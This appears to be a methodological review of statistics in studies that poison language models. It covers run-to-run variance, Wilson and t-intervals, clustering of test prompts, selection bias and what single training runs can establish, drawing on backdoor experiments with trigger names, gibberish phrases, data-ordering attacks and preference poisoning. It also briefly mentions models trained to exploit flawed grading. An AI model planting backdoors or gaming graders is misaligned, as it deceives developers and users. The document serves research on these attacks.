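Clarke and colleagues note that the backdoor first appeared at around one poisoned example per batch. This threshold is not general, because with 1,500 poisoned examples the attack reached between 42% and 62% even when batches averaged 0.48 poisoned examples. Results near the threshold also varied greatly between runs. At a batch size of 128, three runs peaked at 30%, 0% and 0%. Another two runs with the same stated settings gave 0% and 6%, and a further three averaged 21.3%.

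A cleaner test would keep the batch size, learning rate and poisoned examples fixed and change only how the examples are grouped. For instance, researchers could spread 96 poisoned examples over the same 96 batches in three ways: one in every batch, eight in every eighth batch, or 32 in every thirty-second. The examples' average position in training would be nearly the same in each case. If the effect depends on the number of poisoned updates, the first arrangement should work best, and repeated runs would show whether its advantage exceeds the ordinary variation between runs.

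### How much a shuffle changes the result

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, explain mathematically why data order affects training. Each update follows the gradient, the direction in which a small change in the weights would alter the error fastest. Over one pass through the data, the largest part of the total change in the weights is the learning rate η times the sum of all the batches' gradients at the starting weights, which is the same in any order. The next part depends on the order because each update alters the gradients of later batches. It is proportional to η², which fits the noisier Pythia curves at the higher learning rate.

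They then used order as an attack, planting a backdoor in an image classifier without altering any data. They selected clean training images whose combined gradients resembled those of poisoned ones. The attack worked 91 ± 13% of the time when the attacker could inspect the model and 68 ± 19% otherwise, compared with 99% for ordinary data poisoning. A random shuffle would have far smaller effects than this deliberate selection. On a dataset of news texts, even adversarial reordering of whole batches changed test accuracy by less than one percentage point. A newer attack in *Let the Neurons Die* (2026) reorders a short stretch at the start of training, which lowers a small classifier's accuracy but doesn't stop it learning.

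For ordinary shuffles, the best evidence comes from unpoisoned models. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) found that data order and initial weights contributed about equally to the variance in performance. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained five 300-million-weight models for each source of randomness. The standard deviation of the loss, a measure of prediction error, was 0.0072 when only the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two effects were independent and additive, varying both would give about 0.0105. Either source alone seems to produce most of the variation, though estimates from five models are imprecise.

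These results may not apply to attack success. Loss is an average over so much text that moving any ten examples hardly affects it, but a backdoor may depend entirely on ten examples. None of the ordering experiments on poisoned language models isolates the effect of the shuffle by repeating a run and changing only the shuffle.

A study may use several seeds without varying the order of the training data. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a paper on image-and-text models rather than poisoning, reports that its seed controlled the initial weights and dropout but not the shuffle, and that all three runs in each group went through the data in the same order. It describes its standard deviations as a lower bound on the full variation between seeds.

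*Poisoning the Genome* (2026), a study of models trained on DNA sequences, comes close to a design that could isolate the effect of where poison appears in training. For one of its two models, the clean and poisoned runs are identical except in the slots where poison replaces clean data, so any difference between them comes from the poison. But a single fixed seed determines both which poisoned examples are used and which training steps receive them. Separate seeds would let researchers vary the positions while keeping the examples the same.

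## Measurement error from few test prompts and few training runs

The success rates and standard deviations in poisoning papers are estimates. Each rate comes from a limited number of test responses, and each standard deviation usually comes from three to five training runs. Readers can often work out from these counts alone how far off a result could be.

### One trained model

Clarke and colleagues tested each of their models with 50 responses to prompts containing the name Michael. With 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean examples, an average of 72% of the responses were in German. A single model with that rate would have answered in German 36 times out of 50. If the responses are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the typical distance between the measured rate and p, called the standard error, is

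√(p(1 − p)/n),

where n is the number of responses. Putting in the measured rate for p gives 6.3 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured rate, which here means 60% to 84%.

This interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the interval for language-model tests with many questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, accept it for benchmarks with thousands of examples but find that it usually understates uncertainty badly on small, specialised ones. Many poisoning tests are small. Lelle used 60 triggered prompts per adapter, and Souly and colleagues used 300 per model in their gibberish experiments.

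The Wilson interval works better with small samples. It contains every value of p for which the observed result would lie within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from that p and not from the measured rate. Writing q for the measured rate and z for 1.96, the interval is

(q + z²/2n ± z√(q(1 − q)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

For 36 successes in 50, this gives 58% to 83%, which is close to the simpler interval. The two methods differ much more near 0% and 100%. If a model shows the planted behaviour in none of 100 responses, the estimated standard error is zero and the simpler interval has no width. But a model with a true rate of 2% would still produce that result about 13% of the time.

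If the true success rate is p, the chance of no successes in 100 responses is (1 − p)^100, which falls to 5% when p is 2.95%. So when there are no successes in 100 responses, the one-sided 95% upper bound on p is about 3%, and for other sample sizes it is roughly 3/n. This matters most for claims that a backdoor stays inactive without its trigger. Clarke and colleagues often report 0% on control prompts, but for one model and one control name, 0 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to 5.8%.

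### Repeated answers to the same question

The 50 responses in these tests came from ten questions, each asked five times. If a model answers "Tell me a short story." in German once, it will probably do so again, so the five answers contain less information than answers to five different questions would.

Let r be the correlation between two answers to the same question, and m the number of answers per question. The variance of the measured rate is then larger than for independent responses by a factor called the design effect:

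1 + (m − 1)r.

With m = 5 responses per question and a within-question correlation of r = 0.5, the design effect is 3, so 50 responses carry about as much information as 17 independent ones. The Wilson interval for a rate of 72% then widens to 48–88%. The value of 0.5 is only illustrative, but researchers can estimate r from their individual responses. At the extreme, if a model always answers a given question in the same language, the 50 responses amount to ten tests, and zero successes would be compatible with a true rate of up to 26%.

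Miller explains that asking the same questions more often has limited value because it reduces the variance from the randomness of each answer but not the variance from differences between questions. In Miller's example, the questions' success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes the variance between questions 1/12 and the average variance of repeated answers to the same question 1/6. Ten questions with five answers each then give a standard error of 10.8 percentage points. Unlimited answers to the same ten questions would reduce it only to 9.1 points, while 50 different questions answered once each would give 7.1 points.

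Clustering can have a large effect in real tests too. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Treating questions about the same passage as a cluster raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Anthropic recommends grouping results by "the unit of randomization", which in DROP is the passage. In poisoning studies, the unit is often an original question that researchers have expanded into several prompts, as Souly and colleagues did. The number of original questions then matters more than the number of prompts.

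All of this assumes that the questions stand for a larger population. Clarke and colleagues use ten conversational questions to find out whether a model speaks German to Michael in general, so the questions are a small sample, and the choice of questions adds uncertainty. It would add none if someone only wanted to know how the model answers those ten questions.

Some researchers use greedy decoding to remove the randomness of individual answers. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce this noise, because doing so can change the quantity that the test measures. Suppose a model gives the planted one-word answer with probability 40% on every prompt, and one other word the rest of the time. Sampling at temperature 1 would give an attack success rate near 40%, but greedy decoding would give 0%. When one word decides the result, researchers can instead read its probability from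 the model and average over prompts, which removes the sampling noise without changing what they measure.

### Adding training runs

The precision of an average over several training runs depends on two variances. Let B be the variance between the true success rates of different training runs, and W the variance of a single test result within a run, which is roughly p(1 − p). If researchers test each of R runs on n new prompts, with one response per prompt, the variance of the overall average is

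B/R + W/(Rn).

Increasing the number of prompts, n, shrinks only the W term. Suppose the runs' true success rates have a standard deviation of 10 points around an average of 60%, and each run is tested on 500 prompts. Three runs then give a standard error of 5.9 points. Using 5,000 prompts per run lowers it only to 5.8, while doubling the number of runs instead lowers it to 4.2. Extra runs can be fairly quick for small adapters. One adapter run in PoisonForge took Sun and colleagues about 30 minutes on a single graphics processor.

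Most studies test all their runs on the same prompts. If those prompts happen to be easy, every run scores too high, and averaging over runs doesn't correct the error. Let Q be the part of W that comes from some prompts being easier than others. Sharing prompts adds a further term to the variance:

(1 − 1/R)Q/n.

The error from using few test prompts does not shrink as the number of training runs grows, so an average over many runs would still depend on the choice of prompts.

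Shared prompts are an advantage for comparisons, though. When researchers subtract two models' results prompt by prompt, much of the variation in prompt difficulty cancels out. Miller recommends these paired comparisons and gives a formula for the number of questions they need. In one example, detecting a difference of 3 points 80% of the time takes 969 questions. With the stated correlation of 0.5 between the models' scores, the answer should be about 727, because the variance of the difference is 1/12, not 1/9. Both figures are for comparing two particular trained models, and adding questions can't show how much the difference would change if researchers trained both models again.

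The formula can also help estimate how much of an observed spread is due to training. Clarke and colleagues trained five models on 10,000 poisoned and 20,000 clean lists of numbers. At the end of training, the models answered in German 28%, 28%, 38%, 44% and 30% of the time, a standard deviation of 7.1 points. Five identical models would be expected to show a standard deviation of about 6.7 points if each had given 50 independent responses, so these results alone are weak evidence that the models really differed.

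The researchers then replaced half of the clean lists with general instructions, answered by the original model. The rates were 20%, 18%, 36%, 52% and 16%, with a standard deviation of 15.4 points. Sampling alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 6.4 points. Subtracting the sampling variance from the total variance gives an estimated standard deviation between the models of √(15.4² − 6.4²), or 14 points.

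These calculations probably understate the differences between models. All five models answered the same ten questions, so hard questions lowered every score and did not widen the spread. With r = 0.5, sampling would contribute only 4.7 points to the spread in the unmodified mixture, and training would contribute about 5.3 points.

Clarke and colleagues report that replacing half of the clean lists lowered the rate from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who had answered the instructions. With five runs per setting, the fall to 28.4% is 5.2 points with a standard error of 7.6, so it could easily be chance. The fall to 10.4% is much better supported, at 23.2 points with a standard error of 4.6.

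Sampling error may also explain all of the 5.5-point spread in Lelle's results with 19 poisoned examples. If three adapters all had a true success rate of 56% and each was scored on 60 independent responses, their measured rates would have an expected standard deviation of 6.4 points.

### A confidence interval from three runs

The least stable configuration in the PoisonForge seed study had an average success rate of 63.7% over three data seeds, with a standard deviation of 16.2 points. The standard error of the average is 16.2/√3, or 9.4 points. Multiplying it by 1.96, the usual multiplier for a 95% interval, gives a margin of 18 points. That calculation treats the standard deviation as known exactly, but three results give only a rough estimate of it. If results follow a bell curve, an interval calculated this way from three runs contains the true average only 81% of the time.

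Student's t-distribution corrects for this. For three runs it replaces 1.96 with 4.30, so the margin grows to 40 points and the interval runs from 23% to 104%. A success rate cannot exceed 100%, so the bell curve describes results this spread out poorly. Cutting the interval off at 100% would make it look sensible, but it would still be based on the bell curve.

The result also depends on how Sun and colleagues calculated the standard deviation. The margin of 40 points is correct if they divided the sum of squared deviations by two, the number of runs minus one. Some software defaults to dividing by the number of runs. If theirs did, the sample standard deviation would be 19.8 points and the margin 49.

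Working in log-odds keeps the interval between 0% and 100%. A rate of 63.7% has log-odds of 0.56, and the estimated standard deviation s for this configuration is 0.70. The t-interval on this scale runs from −1.18 to 2.30, which converts back to 24% to 91%. The interval is still very wide because changing the scale adds no information. Since the conversion is not linear, the interval is for a typical run and not exactly for the average success rate.

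Log-odds also cause a problem when a run has no successes, because the log-odds of 0% are minus infinity. Researchers often add half a success and half a failure to each run before converting. In one setting, the three models of Clarke and colleagues reached at most 30%, 0% and 0%. With 50 responses per model and this correction, the interval runs from nearly 0% to 89%, and adding a different fraction would change it noticeably.

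Another approach is the bootstrap, in which researchers repeatedly sample from their own results with replacement and recalculate the average each time. This is unreliable with three training runs. There are 27 equally likely ways to draw three results from three runs. The chance of drawing the lowest result all three times is 3.7%, as is the chance of drawing the highest all three times. Both are more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval leaves out at either end, so the simplest bootstrap interval runs from the lowest run to the highest. For a symmetrical distribution, this interval contains the true average only 75% of the time. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for large sets of independent questions.

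A hierarchical model treats each run's successes as random draws at that run's own rate, and the runs' log-odds as scattered around the average for their configuration. If the scatter s is similar across configurations, researchers can estimate it from all of them together. PoisonForge has 48 combinations of model and configuration with three seeds each, which gives 96 independent pieces of information about a shared s, compared with two from a single combination. If s were 0.4, for instance, the interval for the configuration at 63.7% would narrow to between 53% and 74%.

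But that gain depends on assuming that s is shared. If the configurations that look unstable really are less stable than the others, a common value will make their intervals too narrow. A model can let s vary between configurations, but three runs give little information about s for any one configuration, so the result will depend heavily on the assumed distribution. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* describes methods ranging from ordinary error bars to Bayesian models of this general kind. None of these methods can replace further runs in a study with three runs of a single configuration.

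### Reading error bars, bands and medians

Error bars of the same length can mean quite different things in different papers. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) includes a conference checklist that asks authors to state which sources of variation their error bars capture, how they calculated the bars, and whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error. The checklist also warns against symmetrical bars that extend beyond the range of possible values.

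*Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* argues that standard-error bars encourage overconfident conclusions and that many published error bars are not clearly labeled. The problem is worse with few runs. If results are normally distributed, a bar of one standard error either side of the sample mean contains the true mean 68% of the time with many runs, but only 58% of the time with three. With three runs, a bar of one standard deviation either side contains it 77% of the time.

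Souly and colleagues shade a band from the lowest to the highest of three pretraining runs. If a fourth run is done under the same conditions and the runs are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the fourth has a one in four chance of being the lowest and a one in four chance of being the highest. It therefore falls outside the band half the time. For R runs, the chance that the band contains the next one is (R − 1)/(R + 1), so reaching 95% would take 39 runs.

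The table compares this with the chance that the band contains the median of all possible runs. It also shows how the margin of a 95% t-interval shrinks with more runs if the standard deviation stays at 16.2 points.

| Training runs | Band contains the next run | Band contains the median of all possible runs | Margin of the t-interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 75% | 40 |
| 5 | 67% | 94% | 20 |
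| 10 | 82% | 99.8% | 12 |
| 20 | 90% | over 99.9% | 8 |

Going from three runs to five halves the margin of the t-interval, mostly because a better estimate of the standard deviation lowers the multiplier from 4.30 to 2.78.

Souly and colleagues point out that the bands for different model sizes overlap throughout training with 500 poisoned documents. Overlap between bands of three runs is weak evidence that two configurations behave alike. If the results of two configurations were normally distributed with means two standard deviations apart, their bands would still overlap nearly 40% of the time. Two identical configurations would produce completely separate bands in one comparison out of ten. The points along a training curve are also not independent evidence, because the same three runs produce the whole curve.

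A median of five runs can hide two failures if the other three runs succeed. If each run has a 30% chance of failing, the median will show a success 84% of the time, and at a 40% chance of failure it will do so 68% of the time. Souly and colleagues describe each point in their fine-tuning plots as a separate experiment and highlight the median of five. Showing the individual runs makes failures visible, but a reader who takes only the highlighted value learns nothing about the two worst runs.

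### Repeated sampling from one model

PoisonForge's main error bars are necessarily short because they come from three rounds of sampling from one model on 500 prompts. If the prompts' success probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in Miller's example, the rounds would have a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, and their average would have a standard error of about 1.1. Even if every prompt had a success probability of 0.5, the standard error would typically be only 1.3 points. The standard deviation across data seeds in the least stable configuration was more than ten times as large. With 300 rounds, the error bars would shrink to about 0.1 points, but retraining on another draw of poisoned examples would change the result as much as before.

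Statisticians call this mistake pseudoreplication, which means treating repeated measurements of one thing as measurements of several things. The rounds show how much results would vary if the same model were tested again. They are misleading only as evidence about the attack in general, but readers of a benchmark are likely to take them that way.

The same issue can arise with real training runs. In an experiment on models that learn to exploit flawed grading, Clarke and colleagues trained three models per setting, using different seeds but one shared training set. The spread among these models reflects variation from the training seed but not from the choice of training examples. More seeds would improve the estimate only for that training set.

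One of the researchers' repeat experiments shows how far the averages of two small groups of runs can differ. Three models trained on 30,000 examples, 30% of them poisoned, answered in German 58.7% of the time on average. A second set of runs with the same mixture averaged 36.7%. The researchers had generated new training data and switched off dropout for the second set, so either change, or ordinary variation between runs, could explain the 22-point gap. They conclude that neither the height nor the position of the peak in their original curve is certain. An interval based only on the spread within the first three runs would not have accounted for the effect of new data or different dropout.

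### Errors that confidence intervals miss

Confidence intervals describe random error. If a test is biased, a larger sample only narrows the interval around the wrong value.

Reporting the highest of several measured rates biases the result upward. Clarke and colleagues tested their models after every pass through the data and sometimes reported each run's highest rate. Suppose a model's true rate stays at 40% over ten passes, and each test uses 50 independent responses. The highest of the ten measured rates would average about 51%. In the researchers' mixture of 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean examples, the highest rates averaged 86.7%, compared with 72.0% at the end of training. Some models may have lost part of the behaviour by the end of training, but selection would produce a gap even if none had. Testing the chosen version again with new responses, as the researchers did in their experiment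 on flawed grading, removes much of this bias.

Automated scoring has a similar effect. If a scorer recognises a share a of the real successes and wrongly counts a share b of the failures, the measured rate will average

ap + b(1 − p),

whatever the number of prompts. The exact-word search in PoisonForge lowers a and makes the attack look weaker. A lenient judge raises b and makes it look stronger.

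Clarke and colleagues checked by hand how lenient one language-model judge was. They had trained models on obsolete bird names, which led some of the models to write as if they lived in the 19th century, and used the judge to identify responses that showed this persona. A human rater then checked 220 responses that the judge had counted as successes and found a coherent persona in 55.5% of them. On a subsample of 40, the same rater accepted 47.5% and a stricter second rater accepted 27.5%.

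The audited responses came from a group of models whose average success rate reached 47.8% in the most successful mixture. If the first rater's figure holds for that mixture, the rate of coherent personas would be about 27%, and lower on the stricter standard. The audit covered only responses that the judge had accepted, so it does not measure how many successes the judge missed. The evidence that the trigger has an effect is stronger than the evidence for the rate, because many of the rejected responses contained archaic fragments without a consistent persona, and these fragments appeared only when the prompt contained the trigger name.

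## What a single training run can and cannot establish

The number of training runs a study needs depends on what it claims. Poisoning papers make four kinds of claim about an attack: that it can work (existence), that it usually works (reliability), that it works better than another attack (comparison), and that it fails below some amount of poison (absence). One run with a suitable control can establish existence, but none of the other three.

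### What each claim requires

One training run is enough to show that a poisoning attack can work if three conditions hold. First, the poisoned model misbehaved when the trigger was present, more often than chance could explain given the size of the test. Second, an unpoisoned model trained and tested the same way did not. Third, no other difference between the two models could account for the gap. Together, these conditions imply that the poison caused the misbehaviour in that run.

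A single training run provides stronger evidence when the planted behaviour is bizarre, because ordinary variation between runs is then less likely to explain the result. An unlucky seed is very unlikely to make an unpoisoned model write gibberish after one particular phrase. But the phrase itself might disturb any model, and comparing a poisoned model's text with and without the trigger, as Souly and colleagues did, cannot rule this out. Their runs with 100 poisoned documents largely rule it out, because the same trigger did not produce gibberish in those runs.

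PoisonForge is a harder case because one of its planted words is "birds", which an unpoisoned model might well use in a poem. Sun and colleagues checked that the original models never mentioned the planted entities on unrelated tasks, but that check did not cover poems, which the attack targets. Other results in the paper suggest that such accidental mentions are rare. When the researchers trained all of Qwen-2-7B's weights on the poisoned data, rather than just an adapter, average success was only 2.1%.

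A claim of reliability also requires that failures be rare among the runs a developer might have done. A single successful run is very weak evidence for that.

To compare two attacks, researchers need to know how much each attack's results vary between runs, which they can't learn from one run of each. If the results of each attack have a standard deviation of 7 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 7√2, or 9.9 points. An attack that is 5 points better on average would then look worse 31% of the time, and one that is 20 points better would look worse 2% of the time.

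The hardest claim to establish is that an attack never succeeds below a given amount of poisoned data, because it covers every run at every smaller amount, and one counterexample refutes it. A failed run shows only that the attack can fail. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026), which measures how much training a model needs to reach a given level, treats a run that never reaches that level as a lower bound. Similarly, if a model resisted 100 poisoned documents, more were necessary in that run, but another run might have needed fewer.

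### Three successes out of three

An attack that fails in 20% of runs will still succeed three times out of three 51% of the time, since 0.8³ = 0.51. A clean record over three runs is therefore compatible with a fairly unreliable attack. To find out how unreliable, suppose the true failure rate is f. The chance of R successes in R runs is (1 − f)^R, and setting this to 5% gives a one-sided 95% upper bound on f:

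1 − 0.05^(1/R).

After a single successful run, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 95%. The bound falls to 63% after three successes in three runs, 45% after five in five, and 26% after ten in ten. Getting it below 10% takes 29 runs without a failure. These figures assume that the researchers decided what would count as a success before looking at the results.

Pooling results across configurations gives a tighter upper bound on the failure rate. Souly and colleagues trained 24 models with 250 poisoned documents, three for each of eight configurations of model size and dataset size, and report that the attack worked in all of them. If all eight configurations have the same failure rate, the upper bound is 12%. For the 13-billion-parameter model alone, which had three runs, it is 63%. How well the 12% bound is supported depends on how similar the configurations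 are.

The same calculation applies when an attack fails in every run. None of the 24 models trained with 100 poisoned documents learned the backdoor, so under the same assumption the attack could still succeed in up to 12% of such runs. This bound covers only one attack with one way of writing the poison, and a different attack might need fewer documents.

### The case for running once

Researchers most often defend single runs by citing the cost of repeating them. According to *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026), independent repeats are uncommon in comparisons of pretraining methods at the scale of a few billion weights, and two recent comparisons of models with 1 to 8 billion weights used one run per method. The paper used three seeds for nearly all of its main pretraining configurations. In one configuration, training broke down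 under one seed but not the other two. With only one seed, the researchers would have concluded that this configuration was either unusable or stable, depending on the seed.

Repeat runs can use smaller models. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of training tokens. Souly and colleagues gave their standard models about 20 tokens per weight, so compute grew with the square of model size, and one run of the 13-billion-weight model took about as much as 470 runs of the 600-million-weight model. A study with enough compute to train one large model can therefore easily measure the variation in small ones. Small models may vary more or less than large ones, so a few large runs are still necessary to check.

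Relying on a single run is harder to justify in fine-tuning experiments. PoisonForge took about 550 runs and 275 GPU hours. Retraining each of the twelve models in its best configuration under five new data seeds would add 60 runs, or around 30 hours. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of models trained to reason in Greek, one additional training run overturned five conclusions the researchers had already written down. The repeats also showed that differences in accuracy were mostly noise, while the share of reasoning in Greek was a reliable measure that stayed at 100% under all three seeds.

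Researchers can also concentrate repeats near the transition from failure to success, where results vary most. Lelle did this after the one-seed sweep that showed a sudden jump between 10 and 25 poisoned examples. But single runs can misplace the transition. If 10 examples worked in 30% of runs, a single run would show a failure 70% of the time, so the points on either side of the apparent transition are worth repeating too.

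A second defence is that large effects stand out from noise, which is often right, since noise of 7 points will not produce a gap of 90. However, chance alone can produce a gap that large when a backdoor forms in some runs and not in others. If the backdoor forms in half of all runs, two runs of the same attack will differ in outcome half the time. A large gap is convincing only if there is reason to think that runs of this kind of attack do not vary in whether the backdoor forms.

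*What Broke & Why* (2026), a handbook on reinforcement learning for language models, argues that one seed is enough when measurements within the run show that little variation is possible. It gives the example of a technique for generating text faster, whose benefit hardly changed between prompts or temperatures. The handbook does not apply this exception to differences between training runs or claims about stability, so it does not cover most questions about poisoning. In PoisonForge, repeated sampling from one model gave very similar results, even for attacks whose results varied by 16 points when Sun and colleagues redrew the data.

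The best argument for single runs is that they let researchers test more models and conditions. Sun and colleagues found that the success rate was higher with five mentions of the planted entity than with one in all 48 combinations of twelve models and four kinds of entity. If the number of mentions made no difference, such a consistent result would be almost impossible, even though the runs shared a data seed. Spending the same computing time on repeats of one model would have taught them less about whether the pattern is general. But the success rate for any one model and entity still comes from one run, so the breadth of the study supports only the general pattern.

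In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) ran ten experiments inside a single pretraining run, on models of up to 2.7 billion weights. They reproduced several earlier results, including some on poisoning, and found little interaction between the experiments in a separate test. With this approach, studying many attacks takes much less compute. Researchers could also use it to repeat one attack with several triggers and sets of poisoned examples, but all the repeats would share the same initial weights and clean data, so the results would not include variation from those sources.

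*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026), on training with repeated data, combines the two approaches. The researchers explored many configurations with single runs and treated any difference below a stated threshold as unresolved. For the most important comparisons, they trained three or six pairs of models. The two models in each pair shared their seeds so that common effects cancelled. Poisoning studies could do the same, with a threshold based on the measured spread between runs.

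### Which number answers a security question

Even with enough runs, researchers have to decide whether to report the mean, the worst case, or the chance that one run exceeds some level of harm. Imagine two attacks that both average 50% success. The steady one succeeds on half of the prompts in every run, and the erratic one reaches 95% in half of the runs and 5% in the rest. An attacker who has one attempt and needs at least 80% success is better off with the erratic attack, since it reaches that level half the time and the steady one never does. If 20% success is enough, the steady attack is better because it always works. Reporting only the mean would hide this difference. A median above the attacker's threshold is a little more useful because it indicates that the attack will probably work, though it doesn't give the exact probability.

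The mean is the right statistic when harm is proportional to the number of bad responses. Someone estimating total harm across many developers' models could use it and ignore the spread.

A cautious developer may use the highest success rate in a study to estimate how bad the next model could plausibly be, but that maximum tends to rise with the number of runs. A new run has a one-in-four chance of exceeding the highest of three earlier runs, and a 5% chance of exceeding the highest of 19. Researchers who report a worst case should therefore say how many runs it comes from, or estimate a high percentile if they have enough runs.

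A success rate per run that looks reassuring to one developer can still be a serious problem for the industry, because poison on the public web may also reach other developers and give the attacker several attempts. If each training run has a 20% chance of producing a working backdoor and the runs are independent, there is a 67% chance that at least one of five developers will end up with one. The runs would share the same poisoned text, however, which makes their outcomes more alike and lowers the figure.

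Small studies give imprecise estimates of the chance that an adapter will exceed a given success rate. Two of Lelle's three adapters on Llama 3.2 1B exceeded 80% success, so the exact 95% confidence interval for the chance of exceeding 80% runs from 9% to 99%. All three exceeded 25%, which gives a one-sided 95% lower bound of 37% on the chance of exceeding that rate.

### Choosing the best configuration or epoch

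A researcher who reports the highest of several scores is partly choosing the luckiest training run, which a data poisoner cannot do. Suppose 16 configurations are equally good and their results are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 7 points. The score of the apparent best configuration will then, on average, be 1.77 standard deviations, or about 12 points, above the mean they all share.

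PoisonForge's headline result uses each model's best configuration out of 16, from one seed. Choosing the best configuration this way probably overstates the result by less than 12 points, because the configurations differ widely and most had no real chance of coming first. If only two could have come first and they were equally good, the overstatement would be about 4 points. Subtracting that would still put Gemma-2-9B below 70%.

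An attacker could search for the best configuration in private experiments and then use it, so it is reasonable to ask how well that configuration works. Answering this requires a training run that was not used to select it. Testing the selected model on new prompts corrects only for luck in the first test. The model may also have benefited from a lucky draw of poisoned examples or a lucky training order, and those effects remain in its weights.

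Sun and colleagues could use their existing runs for three models to choose each model's best configuration under seed 21, their main seed, and then report that configuration's average under seeds 1 and 42. Averages over all 16 configurations involve no selection, and they changed little between the main results and the three-seed results. They went from 35.8% to 35.7% for Gemma-2-9B, from 37.1% to 34.8% for Qwen-2-7B, and from 43.8% to 41.1% for Llama-3.1-8B.

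Choosing the best epoch, or pass through the data, causes a similar bias. Successive epochs of one run share much of its random variation, so *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* treats saved versions of a model as repeated measurements of one run. Suppose five epochs have the same true mean, a standard deviation of 7 points, and a pairwise correlation of 0.8. The highest score would exceed that mean by about 3.6 points on average, compared with 8.1 points for five independent runs. The average of the five epochs would still have a standard deviation of about 6.4 points between runs, so the smaller bias does not indicate greater precision. Sun and colleagues avoid the bias by always reporting the sixth epoch.

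### Does selected preference poison need a fraction of the data?

Pathmanathan and colleagues (AAAI 2025) claim that, in direct preference optimization, poisoning 0.5% of the preference pairs has about the same effect as poisoning 4–5% at random if the pairs are selected for their influence on training. They give one value for each combination of method, poison share and epoch, based on tests on 200 prompts, and report no seeds, repeated runs or confidence intervals.

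The paper makes two comparisons, and the evidence for them differs. In the simpler one, selected pairs beat random pairs at the same share. For Llama 2 7B at a 0.5% share, GPT-4 rated the model trained on selected pairs 1.16 points more harmful after five epochs. This gap is too large to be explained by the small number of prompts. Ratings from 1 to 5 have a standard deviation of at most about 2, so with 200 prompts the standard error of the difference is at most about 0.2. Variation between training runs could explain the gap only if that variation were fairly large. The gap would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level if the standard deviation between runs were below about 0.42, but the paper gives no estimate of it.

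Consistent results across models and poisoning rates strengthen the evidence from single runs. *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024), a longer version of the paper, repeats the comparison on Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. It uses a reward model trained on clean data to measure the difference in score between responses with and without the trigger. After five epochs, selected pairs beat random pairs at 0.5%, 1%, 4% and 5% poisoning on all three models. If selection made no difference and the comparisons were independent, all twelve would favour selection about once in 4,096 times. They are not fully independent, because the top 1% of pairs includes the top 0.5%, but many of the gaps are also large.

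The second claim, that 0.5% of selected pairs matches 4–5% of random ones, is much weaker. It fits GPT-4's ratings of Llama 2 after five epochs, where selected pairs at 0.5% scored about the same as random pairs at 4% and higher than random pairs at 5%. After three epochs, selected pairs were still behind, at 2.61 compared with 3.18 and 3.20. Close agreement between two single runs is also poor evidence that two attacks are equally strong. If the standard deviation between runs were 0.3, the true difference could be as large as 0.8 in either direction. The reward-model scores after five epochs don't support the match on any of the three models:

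| Model | Selected, 0.5% | Selected, 1% | Random, 4% | Random, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.46 | 2.95 | 3.02 | 4.26 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.62 | 4.57 | 3.01 | 3.57 |
| Gemma 7B | 2.49 | 5.00 | 5.25 | 6.27 |

On this measure, selected pairs at 1% roughly match random pairs at 4% on Llama 2 and Gemma and exceed them on Mistral. That suggests selection reduces the number of poisoned pairs needed by a factor of about four or more, whereas the paper claims a factor of eight to ten. To estimate the reduction more precisely, researchers would need several runs of each method near these percentages. Each random run should use a new draw of pairs, and each selected run should use a newly trained clean model to rank the pairs, because a different ranking could select different poison.

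## What poisoning papers report about runs, test sets and uncertainty

Nobody appears to have published an audit of how often language-model poisoning studies repeat their training runs, so it is hard to say how many papers leave out seeds and repeated runs, as Pathmanathan and colleagues do. Existing reviews cover other features of these papers, or papers from neighbouring fields.

### Audits of poisoning and security research

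The review by Fendley and colleagues is the closest to such an audit. They collected 65 papers on poisoning language models and recorded 34 traits of each, including the models attacked, the computing resources, the percentage of data poisoned, the attack success rate and the defences tested. The traits do not include seeds, number of training runs, number of test prompts or error bars. The review shows that 35 of the papers dealt with defences, but not how many trained the same configuration more than once.

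Their formula for attack success rate also covers the test results of only one trained model. Other researchers use the same term for an average over several training runs, so a reader who sees 90% may not know which measure it is.

The difference matters when papers use a cut-off. According to Fendley and colleagues, researchers commonly count an attack as successful if its success rate exceeds 90%. If an attack averages 88% with a standard deviation of 5 points between runs, about a third of single runs will exceed that cut-off.

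Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, address repetition more directly, but for image classifiers. They found that earlier experiments sometimes used only one set of initial weights, or tested an attack on only one target image. For their own benchmark, they averaged the results of 100 trials per attack. In each trial they picked one of ten saved models, then randomly chose the target image, the class to poison and the images to alter. Two of the attacks aim to make the model misclassify a single image, so a success rate of 92% means 92 of 100 separate attacks worked, whereas in a language-model paper it often means one model misbehaved on 92% of its test prompts.

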